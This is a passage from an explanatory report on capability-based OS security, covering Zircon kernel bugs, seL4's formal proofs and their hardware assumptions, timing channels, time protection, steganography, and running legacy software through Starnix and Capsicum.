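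While working on his artificial bug, Popov found a real one. He wanted to read the kernel's log, which can contain information useful to an attacker. He first requested the log service in his component's manifest, but component manager correctly refused because no parent had offered the service. He then noticed a system call that opens the same log. According to Fuchsia's documentation, the caller had to supply a handle to the root resource, which ordinary programs do not have. The kernel checked any handle it received, but if the caller supplied the value that stands for "no handle", the kernel skipped the check and opened the log. The developers had left a comment in the code as a reminder to require a valid handle in future.

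Google accepted the report and requested an entry for the bug in the public vulnerability register. Aqua Security recommends Fuchsia kernel version 4.1.1 or later because of the bug.

The bug exposed only a log, but it shows where the capability model is fragile. Handles alone do not ensure that a program without a reference has no access. Zircon's developers have to implement that rule separately in every system call that needs it, and the system call table in Popov's build had 176 entries. A call that works without the right handle gives every program ambient authority over whatever the call can access. Fuchsia's build tools could not have caught this mistake because they examine only the manifests, which were correct.

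A missing check can also undermine the previous section's reasoning about confinement. Ana can rely on the diagram only if it includes every arrow between programs. If one program could get text into the kernel's log and every other program could read the log, it would connect programs that had no arrow between them.

Popov found another weakness in the log. Many kernels place their code at a different address each time the machine starts, so that an attacker does not know where to find it. Zircon's developers had written code to do this, but the log showed the same addresses after every restart, a problem they told Popov they already knew about.

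### How many Linux flaws would a microkernel stop?

These studies found too few bugs to show how much a microkernel helps. Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the benefit using all 115 Linux flaws rated critical (9 or more out of 10) by late 2017. They imagined a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the display, running on an operating system that has all of Linux's functions but is built on seL4. Two of the three researchers separately judged whether each flaw could still harm this application, and the third decided when they disagreed. The team excluded three flaws for lack of information.

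Of the remaining 112, they judged that 33 (29%) would not have affected the application. One of these was in a driver for wireless peripherals, where a malformed packet could overwrite kernel memory. If the driver had run in its own process, it could have overwritten only its own memory. Another 12 (11%) were in jobs that any kernel must do itself, such as managing which memory a program may execute, so only a kernel proved correct would have ruled them out.

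In 19 cases (17%), an attacker could still have stopped a service that the application uses, but could not have read or changed the application's data. In 43 cases (38%), the attacker could have read or changed some data without controlling the whole machine. The last five (4%) would have stayed critical. Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical, with a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points. A proved kernel would have eliminated 40% of the flaws completely, but Zircon has no proof, so the figure that applies to Fuchsia is 29%.

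There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. In *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security*, Heiser (blogging as microkerneldude, 2018) wrote that he had spent about 25 years improving microkernels, so he was hardly neutral. Nobody has built the system he and his colleagues imagined. They also assumed an application that trusts the services it uses as little as possible, for example by encrypting its files before storing them. They call this a best case and accept that most current applications do not work that way.

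Some of the judgements are debatable. The paper's text describes one Linux file system flaw as allowing only denial of service, but the results table also lists it as a threat to secrecy and integrity. The study also counts the flaws that a microkernel would remove but not those it might add, such as a file server that confuses two of its clients. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the finding that most critical flaws would do less damage could hold despite quite a lot of such errors.

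### What seL4's proofs establish

seL4's developers wrote a specification, a precise mathematical description of what every system call may do. They then proved theorems about the specification and the code with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof.

The first theorem is functional correctness. According to seL4's page on its proofs, the C code behaves exactly as the specification describes, "and nothing more". The proof covers every system call, with any arguments, in any state the kernel can reach. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of or a fuzzer generated. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team finished the proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Isabelle.

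A proof like this would have exposed Zircon's mistake with the log. If the specification requires a handle to the root resource to open the log, code that opens it without one violates the specification, and the proof fails. The theorem also rules out whole classes of programming error, including buffer overflows and the use of invalid pointers. Popov's artificial bug would have made the proof fail for similar reasons.

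A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows something unsafe, such as letting anyone read the log. The developers therefore proved further theorems about the specification, which also apply to the code because the code matches the specification. The EROS proof in the previous section did not extend to its kernel's code in this way.

seL4's integrity theorem means a program cannot change data unless its capabilities authorise the change. Suppose Ana's viewer and her password manager run on seL4, and the viewer has no capability to write to the manager's memory. No sequence of system calls will let the viewer alter the passwords stored there, even if an attacker wrote the viewer. But if whoever set up the system gave both programs a shared block of writable memory, the theorem allows the viewer to change it. A related property, availability, means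 the viewer cannot interfere with the manager's access to its own resources.

Confidentiality concerns what a program can learn. Informally, if two runs of the machine differ only in the passwords that the manager stores, the viewer must see the same things in both. This is harder to achieve than integrity, because almost any number the kernel returns might depend on another program's secret. The theorem is also narrower, because it applies only between what seL4 calls domains. These are groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate slots of a fixed schedule. The theorem does not cover anything a program could learn from timing.

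All this concerns C code, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Heiser (2026) points out that the compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably has bugs. It may also interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proofs. An early account of the proof, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers later built an automatic tool that proves, for some processors, that the machine code does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler on those processors.

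The theorems don't cover programs outside the kernel, such as the file server. A bug there could give the viewer Ana's tax returns even if the kernel worked correctly.

### Where the proofs apply, and what they cost

Each proof holds for a particular processor and set of kernel features. The table combines the list in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer results from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work. The last column follows Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. A dash means nobody has announced a complete proof.

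| Kernel version | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one board) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | yes, except an optional shortcut for common messages | – | – | – |

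The mixed-criticality version gives better control over processor time, so urgent and less urgent programs can share a machine. Its correctness proof dates from June 2026. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the kind of processor in most phones, followed in August. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran AI agents on an emulated 64-bit Arm machine.

If Ana ran untrusted programs on an ordinary laptop with an Intel or AMD processor, she would have seL4's correctness theorem but neither the integrity nor the confidentiality theorem. She would also have to use a single processor core to stay within the proofs, which do not cover the multicore version of the kernel. The developers plan to verify a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. In a 2024 presentation, the seL4 Foundation counted 18 of 32 existing configurations as verified.

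The seL4 proofs run to more than a million lines, roughly a hundred for each line of the kernel's C code, according to Andronick's *The seL4 Verification Journey* (2022). They also take years to extend. Proofcraft announced the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm in 2024, the integrity proof in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in 2026, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Changes to the kernel also take more work, because somebody has to repair the proofs. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a small example. The constant for the highest address available to programs had inconsistent meanings on different processors. Correcting it would have broken existing programs and required changes to the proofs, so the developers added a second constant and advised people to stop using the first. A team that adds features as often as Fuchsia's does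 would run into this problem all the time.

### What the proofs assume

A proof about a kernel applies to a real machine only as far as its mathematical model of that machine is right. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where the model might be wrong. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, which mostly handle entry to and exit from the kernel, are correct. They start after the kernel has loaded, so they leave out about 1,200 lines of code that run at boot. They also assume that the processor works as modeled and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.

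A less obvious assumption concerns the address tables that confine programs. The kernel uses the same tables, so a mistake in them could change what its own instructions do. The developers worked out which conditions would prevent this and proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle cannot confirm that they thought of every condition.

The record so far suggests that the proofs are reliable and that their assumptions are the weak point. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the proved code since 2009. In the same period they found small defects in every class of unproved code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware. They are describing their own product, but they also cite an outside test of CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. Researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce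 wrong code. They found no such errors in its then-current development version, but found some in every other compiler they tested.

seL4's proofs assume that cache operations work, and the July 2026 release shows how that assumption can fail. On 32-bit Arm, a program with certain memory capabilities could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use. The seL4 Foundation rated this flaw critical, and it affected proved versions of the kernel. Systems built with Microkit, seL4's toolkit for fixed sets of programs, were safe because they do not give their programs the necessary capabilities. A second flaw, also present in some proved versions, could let one program's activity change a register that belonged to another program.

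Versions without proofs had worse problems. The same release fixed a flaw in versions that use Intel's hardware support for virtual machines. It let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it work together to run their own code inside the kernel. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another flaw in unproved support for virtual machines, present since version 4, that could crash the kernel. Evidently, even a small kernel from a very careful team can keep a serious bug for many versions if nobody proves the code. Proof work on the mixed-criticality versions also uncovered a number of the problems that the July release fixed.

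### Devices that bypass the kernel

The assumption about devices is probably the easiest to break. When a program reads or writes memory, the processor's memory management unit looks up the address in tables that the kernel controls and blocks access to anything outside the memory the program may use. Devices such as network cards and disk controllers do not go through this unit. They use direct memory access (DMA) to copy data to and from memory themselves, at addresses the driver gives them.

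Suppose Ana installs a network card whose driver comes from a company she knows nothing about. On seL4 the driver is an ordinary process, with capabilities for the card's controls and for some memory to hold packets. The driver cannot write to the kernel's memory itself, but it can tell the card to store the next packet at an address inside the kernel, and the card will do it. No program makes a system call for this write, so the kernel never checks a capability. The packet could overwrite the kernel's code or its record of which processes hold which capabilities.

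None of this contradicts the theorems, because they assume that a machine has no such devices or that they behave correctly. The seL4 Foundation says that for the proofs to apply, developers must formally verify the driver of any device with direct memory access. In practice, this would mean verifying a new driver for almost every piece of fast hardware.

An IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) greatly reduces the problem. It sits between devices and memory and checks the addresses that devices use, just as the ordinary memory management unit checks those that programs use. The kernel sets which memory each device may reach, and the IOMMU blocks every other transfer. With an IOMMU, Ana's network card could store packets only in the driver's own memory.

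Quarkslab found that Zircon uses the IOMMU to restrict each driver process's devices to that process's memory. Without this restriction, an attacker who used the bug to take over the USB driver could have escaped its process by using the hardware to overwrite the kernel. The microkernel study presumably depends on the same protection wherever it counts a driver flaw as harmless.

Software still has to program the IOMMU correctly, and according to the seL4 Foundation, none of seL4's verified configurations takes the IOMMU into account. A developer who uses an IOMMU with seL4 therefore relies on unproved code to meet a condition that the proofs assume, though this is still far better than trusting every driver.

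In *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, Meier and Liu (2024) object that seL4's assumptions about hardware "don't match reality". A modern chip contains many small processors, each running its own software from the manufacturer, and Meier and Liu describe the whole as a distributed system of untrustworthy firmware. The kernel controls the main processor, but some of the others may be able to access memory without its permission. Meier and Liu propose to describe real hardware mathematically, use that description to work out which parts have to trust which, and treat seL4 as the driver for the main processor only.

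An attacker can also use a device to get around the kernel without touching the kernel's memory. One of the five flaws that stayed critical in the study by Biggs and colleagues was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a shared connection between chips, which an attacker could use to replace the software that starts the phone. The phone did not check that software for a valid signature, so the attacker would be in control before the kernel began to run. Fuchsia's verified boot should detect such a change if the manufacturer sets it up properly.

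### AI-assisted bug finding

Finding kernel bugs used to take rare skill and a lot of time, so people could assume that many would stay hidden. AI models have made that assumption much less safe. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that over 99% of these flaws were still unpatched. Compare the Cloud's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview Found Critical Flaws in Every Major Browser* mentions a bug that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its emphasis on security, for 27 years.

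By 2 November, the total had grown to 37,966 possible flaws in other people's software, found by Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or about one in eight. The figures cover all kinds of software, so they do not show how many bugs remain in any particular kernel, but they suggest that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. That is bad for any system whose safety depends on a large body of unproved code.

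Being unusual might protect Zircon for a while. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier argues that language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as the Linux kernel and popular browsers, and less well on specialised systems. Zircon's code is public, but far fewer people have written about it than about Linux. Schneier also says that an attacker who knows an unusual system well could still use a model to search it for flaws much more effectively. Google's developers can run the same kind of search first.

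seL4's developers have already had to respond to this kind of scrutiny. Their 17.0.0 release, in the second half of 2026, fixed problems in versions without proofs and in the parts of proved versions that the proofs leave out. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them, without specifying whether a model or a person had found them. The release fits the earlier record, in which the defects turned up outside the proved code. A better search cannot find a violation of a theorem whose assumptions hold, so attackers with better tools will presumably spend their time on boot code, cache handling, devices and the programs above the kernel.

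AI may also make proofs easier to produce. In a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds systems on seL4, argued that AI is rapidly making formal methods easier to use. If he is right, the versions of seL4 for laptops and multicore machines could get their missing proofs sooner. Proving Zircon correct would take much more work, because its developers would first need a complete mathematical specification of what each of its many system calls should do, and would have to keep it up to date as the kernel changed.

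## What can still leak through timing and shared hardware?

A program with no capability to send anything out can still signal to another program on the same machine by changing how fast the other program runs. Researchers working on seL4 have designed a defence called time protection, but ordinary Intel and Arm processors lack some of the instructions it needs, and nobody has finished proving that it works. Even perfect time protection would not stop a program from hiding data in the output it is supposed to produce.

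### Signalling through a cache

Suppose Ana's tax calculator and the vendor's program, which has a network connection, share no capabilities but take turns on one processor core. Reading from main memory is slow, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. A program can detect that some of its reads finish sooner than others, even though it cannot look inside a cache.

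The vendor's program first fills the cache by reading a large block of its own memory. Then the calculator runs. To send a 1, it reads enough of its own memory to push the vendor's data out of the cache, and to send a 0, it leaves that data in place. When the vendor's program runs again, it reads its block again and times the read. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0. Each program reads only memory it holds a capability for, so the kernel allows every read.

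Other parts of the processor that store traces of recent activity can also carry signals between programs, such as the branch predictor, which predicts what a program will do next. Two programs on different cores can signal each other by competing for the connection to main memory.

Caches also make the shared tax tables in the earlier confinement diagram unsafe, even if both programs can only read them. The vendor's program will read a row faster if the calculator has just read it.

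In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) distinguish covert channels, where the sender cooperates, as the calculator does here, from side channels, where the sender is a victim that leaks information by accident during its normal work. They reproduced a known side-channel attack on GnuPG, an encryption program. While GnuPG decrypted a file, a spy program on another core watched part of a cache that both cores shared. GnuPG left a detectable trace there each time it squared a number, and the gaps between traces revealed the secret key, with long gaps for ones and short gaps for zeros.

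A covert channel is usually faster than a side channel, because the sender can choose a clear signal and repeat it. It also matters more for confinement, since Ana has to assume that the calculator's author wants to leak her figures.

### Where Spectre fits

Spectre is a family of attacks that leak secrets through a processor's cache. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and runs the next instructions before it knows whether the guess was right. If it was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded instructions have already changed the cache. A Spectre attacker provokes a wrong guess inside a victim's code, so that the code briefly reads a secret and then accesses a memory location that depends on it. The attacker works out the location by timing reads.

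In a Spectre attack, the attacker makes selected fragments of the victim's code transmit data, so those fragments act as the sender in a covert channel. As in a side channel, the victim's programmer did nothing wrong. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes this as building a Trojan out of innocent code. People used to consider covert channels a lesser threat because they needed an insider's help. Since Spectre, Ana has to worry about them even in a password manager whose developer she trusts.

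New processors still have the problem. Lukas Gerlach (2026) of the German security institute CISPA wrote on a Linux developers' mailing list in January that vulnerable cores using RISC-V, an open instruction set, were already on the market. An existing instruction stopped one type of Spectre attack on the cores he and his colleagues tested, but slowed those cores significantly. Simpler cores that run instructions strictly in order did not need this defense.

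### Partition, flush and pad

Taking away the receiver's clock is one possible defence, but Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible except in extremely constrained settings, because ordinary software needs to know the time. An attacker also may not need a clock on the same machine. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, a paper from August 2026, is about leaks in the cloud that use remote timers.

Time protection removes the sharing that makes timing leaks possible. It works only between seL4's domains, not between programs in the same domain.

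The kernel partitions the large caches by sorting memory into "colours" that never compete for the same part of the cache. It can do this because the physical address of data determines where it can go in these caches. The kernel then gives some colours to the calculator's domain and others to the vendor's. On seL4 this also separates most of the kernel's own data, because each program supplies the memory for the kernel's records about it.

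The kernel's own code is harder to separate. Ge and colleagues built a channel between two programs whose memory they had already partitioned. The sender made one of three system calls or did nothing, and the receiver looked for traces the kernel's code had left in the cache. The channel carried 395 bits a second. They closed it almost completely by giving each domain its own copy of the kernel.

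The branch predictors and some caches inside a core are too small to partition, and the kernel does not control where data goes in them. It therefore flushes them (resets them to a fixed state) whenever it switches domains.

Flushing creates a new signal, because it takes longer when the previous program has changed a lot of cached data. On an Arm processor, a sender could transmit 1.4 bits per attempt this way. The kernel therefore pads each switch to a fixed duration longer than the worst case. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other domains, since a program could otherwise set a timer to go off during another domain's turn.

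### Measured leakage and cost

Ge and colleagues measured leakage as mutual information, the average number of bits an ideal receiver could learn from each attempt. Random variation can make a closed channel appear to leak slightly, so they also calculated how much apparent leakage chance alone could explain. The table gives some of their results in millibits, or thousandths of a bit, per attempt.

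| Shared hardware | Unprotected | With time protection | Explainable by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Intel, branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The second-level cache on the Intel processor still leaked. Ge and colleagues blame the prefetcher, which loads data that a program is likely to need soon. When they switched it off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the 4.1 that chance could explain. The first-level Arm result is weaker evidence than it looks, because that much random variation could mask a real leak of several millibits.

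Time protection slowed programs only slightly in these tests. With 10-millisecond turns and half the cache, the worst slowdown among the benchmark programs was 5.5%, and it fell to 0.4% when that program got three quarters of the cache. Some programs ran faster, because a hostile program could no longer push their data out of the cache. The tests used only a few scientific and graphics programs, so the slowdown could be considerably larger on a laptop with dozens of domains, each with a small slice of the cache.

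### Why processors lack the instructions

An instruction set specifies each instruction's result but not how long it takes, so manufacturers can redesign caches and predictors without breaking old programs. Because this hardware never affects a program's results, manufacturers had no need to give software a way to reset it.

The Intel processor in these tests had an instruction to flush every cache, but none to flush only the first level. Flushing everything made a domain switch take 271 microseconds. Ge and colleagues cut this to 30 microseconds by having the kernel read and jump through enough memory to displace the first-level caches' old contents. This workaround depends on undocumented details of how the processor chooses what to replace. They estimate that dedicated instructions would flush the first level in well under one microsecond.

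*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors Trustworthy Systems tested had no way to flush many of the other parts inside the core, and that some of these parts could not be switched off. The group's project page, *Time Protection*, concludes that complete time protection "is not possible on present hardware".

Researchers at ETH Zürich have shown that the missing instruction is easy to build. They added one called `fence.t` to an open RISC-V core. It resets everything inside the core that could affect timing, then waits until a set time has passed. *Hardware Support for Time Protection* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) reports that it cut leakage through the first-level data cache from 1,667 millibits to 21.7, a level that chance could explain. A version for a faster core that runs instructions out of order cut leakage from 4,283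 millibits to 64.3, also within the range of chance. The average slowdowns were 0.7% and 1.0%. The team has also put the instruction into a test chip.

Leaks through memory chips and through the connections between cores were still open problems in 2024. Time protection designs so far avoid leaks through those connections by letting only one domain run at a time, even on a multicore machine, so Ana could not leave the calculator running on one core while she used her browser on another.

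A standard instruction would let manufacturers add the feature with some confidence that software would use it. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, has a group for this purpose. According to the *Timing Fences Task Group TG Charter*, the group hopes to need only one or two instructions. The group was discussing a draft in February 2025, but the *RISC-V Tech Journal* shows it was looking for a chair and vice-chair in January 2026. As of late August, RISC-V International's list of votes for 2026 included none on a timing fence specification.

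### Proving the absence of a timing channel

seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out timing because its method "has no concept of time", as Heiser and Klein explain in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019). Adding one seemed hopeless, because it would take an exact model of a processor whose manufacturer keeps the details secret.

Buckley and colleagues found a way to check for timing leaks without measuring time. For each domain, they work out every memory address the kernel might touch on its behalf. If all those addresses lie in the domain's own part of the cache, and the kernel resets everything else at each switch, then other domains' activity cannot affect its speed. The argument holds regardless of which data the processor keeps in its caches, provided the hardware can partition and reset them.

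In 2023, Buckley and colleagues showed that a kernel enforces time protection if it accesses only permitted addresses, but they had not yet proved that seL4 meets this condition. Their work also exposed a mistake in the earlier design by Ge and colleagues, which loaded shared kernel data into the cache at each switch to leave the cache in a known state. This works only if one knows exactly how the cache replaces its contents.

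The project paused when its funding ran out and restarted in January 2025. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison reported that the proofs for both the abstract model and the C code were still in progress. The team had switched to a new approach that disturbs seL4's existing proofs less, because the original one caused more than 685 breakages in them.

These proofs assume complete isolation between domains, but useful programs need to communicate. Communication is hard to keep one-way, because the reader can signal back to the writer by choosing which parts of a shared buffer to read. The kernel can prevent this by copying the data between separate buffers at each switch, which adds roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page. Sison's group is now testing a RISC-V cache that can flush one partition at a time, which may make the copying unnecessary. Nobody has verified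 either method yet.

Someone also has to show that the hardware does what the software relies on it to do. A German company, PlanV, is working on a proof for `fence.t`. *Granite* (2026) presents a more general method for proving that a processor design leaks nothing through timing beyond what a written contract allows.

### How much a slow channel can carry

If Ana cannot close a channel, she can try to slow it down, for example by switching between domains less often. This protects large secrets better than small ones, because the time needed to leak a secret is its size in bits divided by the channel's capacity in bits per second.

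| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit a second | At 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An income below one million, in whole dollars | 20 | 20 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | about 4 minutes | 0.26 seconds |
| A 3-megabyte photograph | 24 million | 278 days | under 7 hours |
| A terabyte of records | 8 trillion | about 250,000 years | about 250 years |

Limiting bandwidth can therefore keep a large archive from leaking in full, but it does almost nothing to protect a key or a password. To keep a 256-bit key from leaking completely within ten years, Ana would have to hold the channel to one bit every two weeks. No measurement comes close to showing a rate that low. Ge and colleagues treat anything below one millibit per attempt as closed or negligible. Their kernel experiment made 500 attempts a second, so that threshold allows half a bit a second, enough to leak the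 key in under nine minutes. A real attacker would extract data more slowly than this theoretical limit, and longer turns would slow the channel further, but a few hours would still be enough.

Large archives are also less safe than the table suggests. A malicious program can search the terabyte for passwords and account numbers and send those first. If the archive is encrypted and the attacker already has a copy, the program only needs to send the key.

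It is safer to keep small secrets away from untrusted programs. A program that needs to sign documents can hold a capability for a signing service instead of the key itself. The program can still misuse the service while it has access, but it has no key to send. The service still needs protection from side channels, as the attack on GnuPG shows. It also helps to change keys often, because a key that takes a day to leak is less useful to an attacker if it expires after an hour.

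### Hidden data in permitted output

Even if future hardware and proofs close every timing channel, a program can still hide data in its output, a practice called steganography. The calculator has to give Ana an answer, and the image viewer may have to produce a picture for her to publish. A 12-megapixel photograph stores three colour values for each pixel. Changing the last bit of each value makes no visible difference, yet those bits can hold 4.5 megabytes, far more than a key needs. If the program encrypts the data before hiding it, the changed bits look like the random noise that a camera produces.

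No kernel can close this channel, because Ana has authorised the output and the kernel cannot determine which of its bits she needs. Ge and colleagues accept a similar limit for cloud computing. Customers' virtual machines can communicate with the outside world, so covert channels there are "impossible to prevent", and time protection is intended to stop only side channels.

If Ana would accept any of N different outputs, the program can leak up to log₂ N bits through its choice of output. A list of 58 names can be arranged in more than 2²⁵⁶ ways, so if Ana would accept any order, the order alone can carry a 256-bit key. A trusted program can close that channel by sorting the list before it leaves the machine. The timing of the output can also carry data, unless the system releases results on a fixed schedule.

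Restricting the form of the output works well for some jobs. If the calculator may return only a whole number of dollars below a million, each answer can carry at most 20 bits, and fewer if Ana can check that the answer is right. The restriction works badly for pictures, prose and program code, where a huge number of versions would be acceptable. A cap on output size, like a cap on speed, still lets small secrets out. At one megabyte a day, a terabyte would take more than 2,700 years to leave, but a 32-byte key could leave on the first day.

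Data hidden in the picture does no harm while the picture stays with Ana, who already has any secrets it might contain. Those secrets could leak if she publishes the picture or passes it to a program with a network connection. Before she does either, she has to consider that the picture might contain anything the viewer could read while making it, including other photographs in the folder.

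## Can existing software run under capabilities?

Most existing software can run on a capability system, but an unmodified program usually has to run inside an imitation of Linux, where Linux's access rules still apply. Ordinary programs rely on a global file system, user accounts and the ability to open anything by name. Engineers have accommodated them in four ways: imitating Linux, adding capabilities to Unix, compiling programs for a new interface, and running a whole guest system in a virtual machine. Each approach puts the security boundary in a different place. CHERI, a processor design, can also separate the parts of a single program from each other.

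### Imitating Linux on Fuchsia

Fuchsia's developers began with POSIX Lite, a partial imitation of POSIX, the standard that describes what Unix-like systems offer to programs. A developer recompiles a program for Fuchsia, and a library inside its process turns Unix calls such as `open` into messages to Fuchsia's services. POSIX Lite leaves out whatever the capability model forbids. For example, the Unix call `kill` stops a process identified only by its number, so a Fuchsia version of the program has to use a Zircon call that requires a handle to the process. Fuchsia's *libc* also lists signals, `fork` (which copies the running process) and `exec` (which replaces it with another program) as missing. The library can use only the handles its process holds, so the component is still the security boundary. If Ana's image viewer used POSIX Lite, it could still access only her pictures folder and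 the log.

POSIX Lite works only if somebody has the source code. Android apps often include parts that their developers compiled for Linux, and Google cannot recompile those. Fuchsia's *RFC-0082* (2021) therefore proposed Starnix, a Fuchsia program that carries out Linux system calls for unmodified Linux programs. According to Fuchsia's *Starnix kernel*, the goal is "bug-for-bug compatibility". The developers write tests as Linux programs, confirm that the tests pass on Linux, and then work on Starnix until the tests pass there too.

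Suppose the viewer exists only as a Linux program. Starnix creates a Zircon process whose memory has two halves, with the viewer in the lower half and Starnix's own code and data in the upper half. Zircon runs the viewer in restricted mode, in which it can access only the lower half. Fuchsia's *Starnix syscalls* and *RFC-0082* together show what happens when Ana crops a picture and the viewer calls `write` to save it:

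1. The viewer executes the processor's system call instruction, giving the Linux number for `write`, the number of its open file and the location of the data. The processor jumps to Zircon.
2. Zircon finds that the thread is in restricted mode. It saves the contents of the processor's registers and passes control to Starnix, in the upper half of the same process.
3. Starnix looks up the file number in a table that it keeps for the viewer. The entry typically leads to a channel connected to a file server.
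4. Starnix puts the data into a Fuchsia message that requests a write, and sends the message over the channel.
5. The file server decides whether this connection may write, just as it would for any other Fuchsia program, and replies. Starnix stores the result where a Linux program expects it, and Zircon resumes the viewer.

The viewer never holds a handle and cannot make a Zircon system call, because Zircon redirects every attempt to Starnix. Starnix holds the handles for all the Linux programs it serves and has to use the right one for each request, much like Hardy's compiler.

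The boundary is the container, which consists of a copy of the Starnix kernel, some disk images and all the Linux processes that run on them. Fuchsia's *Starnix containers* explains that a container is itself a component, so its parent controls what everything inside it can reach. If nobody routes Ana's tax returns to the container, no Linux program in it can open them.

Inside the container, Starnix restores ambient authority. It builds a "global" file system from the container's namespace and keeps user and group IDs for each process. It also includes SELinux, which enforces access rules that individual Linux users cannot override, as Fuchsia's *Linux Security Modules for Starnix* describes. If the viewer and a tax program share a container and an account, the viewer can generally read the tax program's files, as it could on Linux.

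A bug in Starnix could let a program bypass even the Linux rules. In the design described by Fuchsia's *RFC-0261* (2022), which introduced restricted mode, all of a container's processes share one handle table and one region of memory. An attacker who broke from the lower half of one process into the upper half might take over every process in the container. The developers wrote Starnix in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. However, Starnix cannot use the processor features that stop a kernel from accidentally running a user program's code, because the processor treats Starnix as an ordinary program. The developers considered isolating the copies of Starnix from each other, but this would have made Starnix harder to write and probably slower.

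Fuchsia's July 2026 release fixed privilege-escalation flaws in how Starnix handles user and group IDs (Fuchsia, 2026). Starnix has users and a superuser, which Zircon lacks. An attacker who became superuser in a container would still have only the container's capabilities.

Ana could give the viewer its own container, which *RFC-0082* recommends for programs that need strong isolation from each other. Each container needs its own Linux environment, so a product with many Linux programs will probably run some of them in the same container. Developers also cannot easily restrict a Linux program further by having it use Fuchsia's capabilities. Fuchsia's *As She Is Spoke* advises against giving Linux programs any feature that Linux lacks, because some programs might come to depend on it.

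### Adding capabilities to Unix

Capsicum keeps Unix but lets a running program give up its ambient authority. *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes how they added it to FreeBSD, a Unix-like system. According to FreeBSD's manual, the system has included Capsicum since version 9.0. A program enters capability mode by calling `cap_enter`. From then on, the program and every process it starts cannot use global names, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses, and they cannot switch back. They can still use the file descriptors they hold, and a descriptor for a folder lets them open files inside it.

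Ordinary descriptors allow too much for this purpose, since even a read-only descriptor lets a program change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore attaches a set of rights to a descriptor, chosen from about 60, and a program can remove rights but not add them. The kernel checks these rights in the function that turns a descriptor's number into an open file. Watson and colleagues changed this function so that kernel code calling it will not compile unless it specifies which rights it needs. This makes it hard to forget a check, but it would not catch a system call that never looks up a descriptor, which was the mistake with Zircon's log.

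One example is gzip, a standard tool for compressing and decompressing files. Its decompression code has had security bugs, and gzip normally runs with all of its user's access. If Ana decompresses a malicious archive, the archive's author might be able to take over gzip and read her tax returns.

In the Capsicum version, the main gzip process keeps Ana's access. It reads her command, opens the archive and the output file, and starts a second process in capability mode to do the decompression. It sends that process the descriptors for the two files, with rights only to read, write and move around within them. An attacker who takes over the second process can ruin the output but cannot open another file or connect to the network.

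The change added 409 lines to gzip, about 16% of its code, and 2.4 milliseconds to each run. For files larger than about half a megabyte, the two versions' running times were within 5% of each other. Watson and colleagues' first attempt unexpectedly ran faster than the original because they had forgotten to send the compression level to the second process, so it used the wrong algorithm. The compiler could not detect the omission because the variable existed in both processes.

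Other programs needed much less work. tcpdump, which displays network traffic, needed only two added lines to enter capability mode just before it starts reading packets. However, it could no longer look up host names, because a system library did not open its configuration file until the first lookup, by which time capability mode blocked access to it. Watson and colleagues solved this by having tcpdump send its lookups to a separate program with the necessary access. FreeBSD now has a library, libcasper, for such helper services. A program starts a helper before entering capability mode and sends it requests afterwards. The helper keeps its access to global names, so it must limit which requests it accepts.

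With Capsicum, the program's developer decides where to put the boundary. This works well when a trustworthy program handles malicious data, as gzip does, but poorly when the program itself is malicious. Ana's viewer could avoid confinement by never calling `cap_enter`. A trusted launcher could enter capability mode before starting the viewer, but a viewer written for ordinary Unix would probably fail the first time it tried to open a file by its path.

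### Sandboxing Chrome with seccomp

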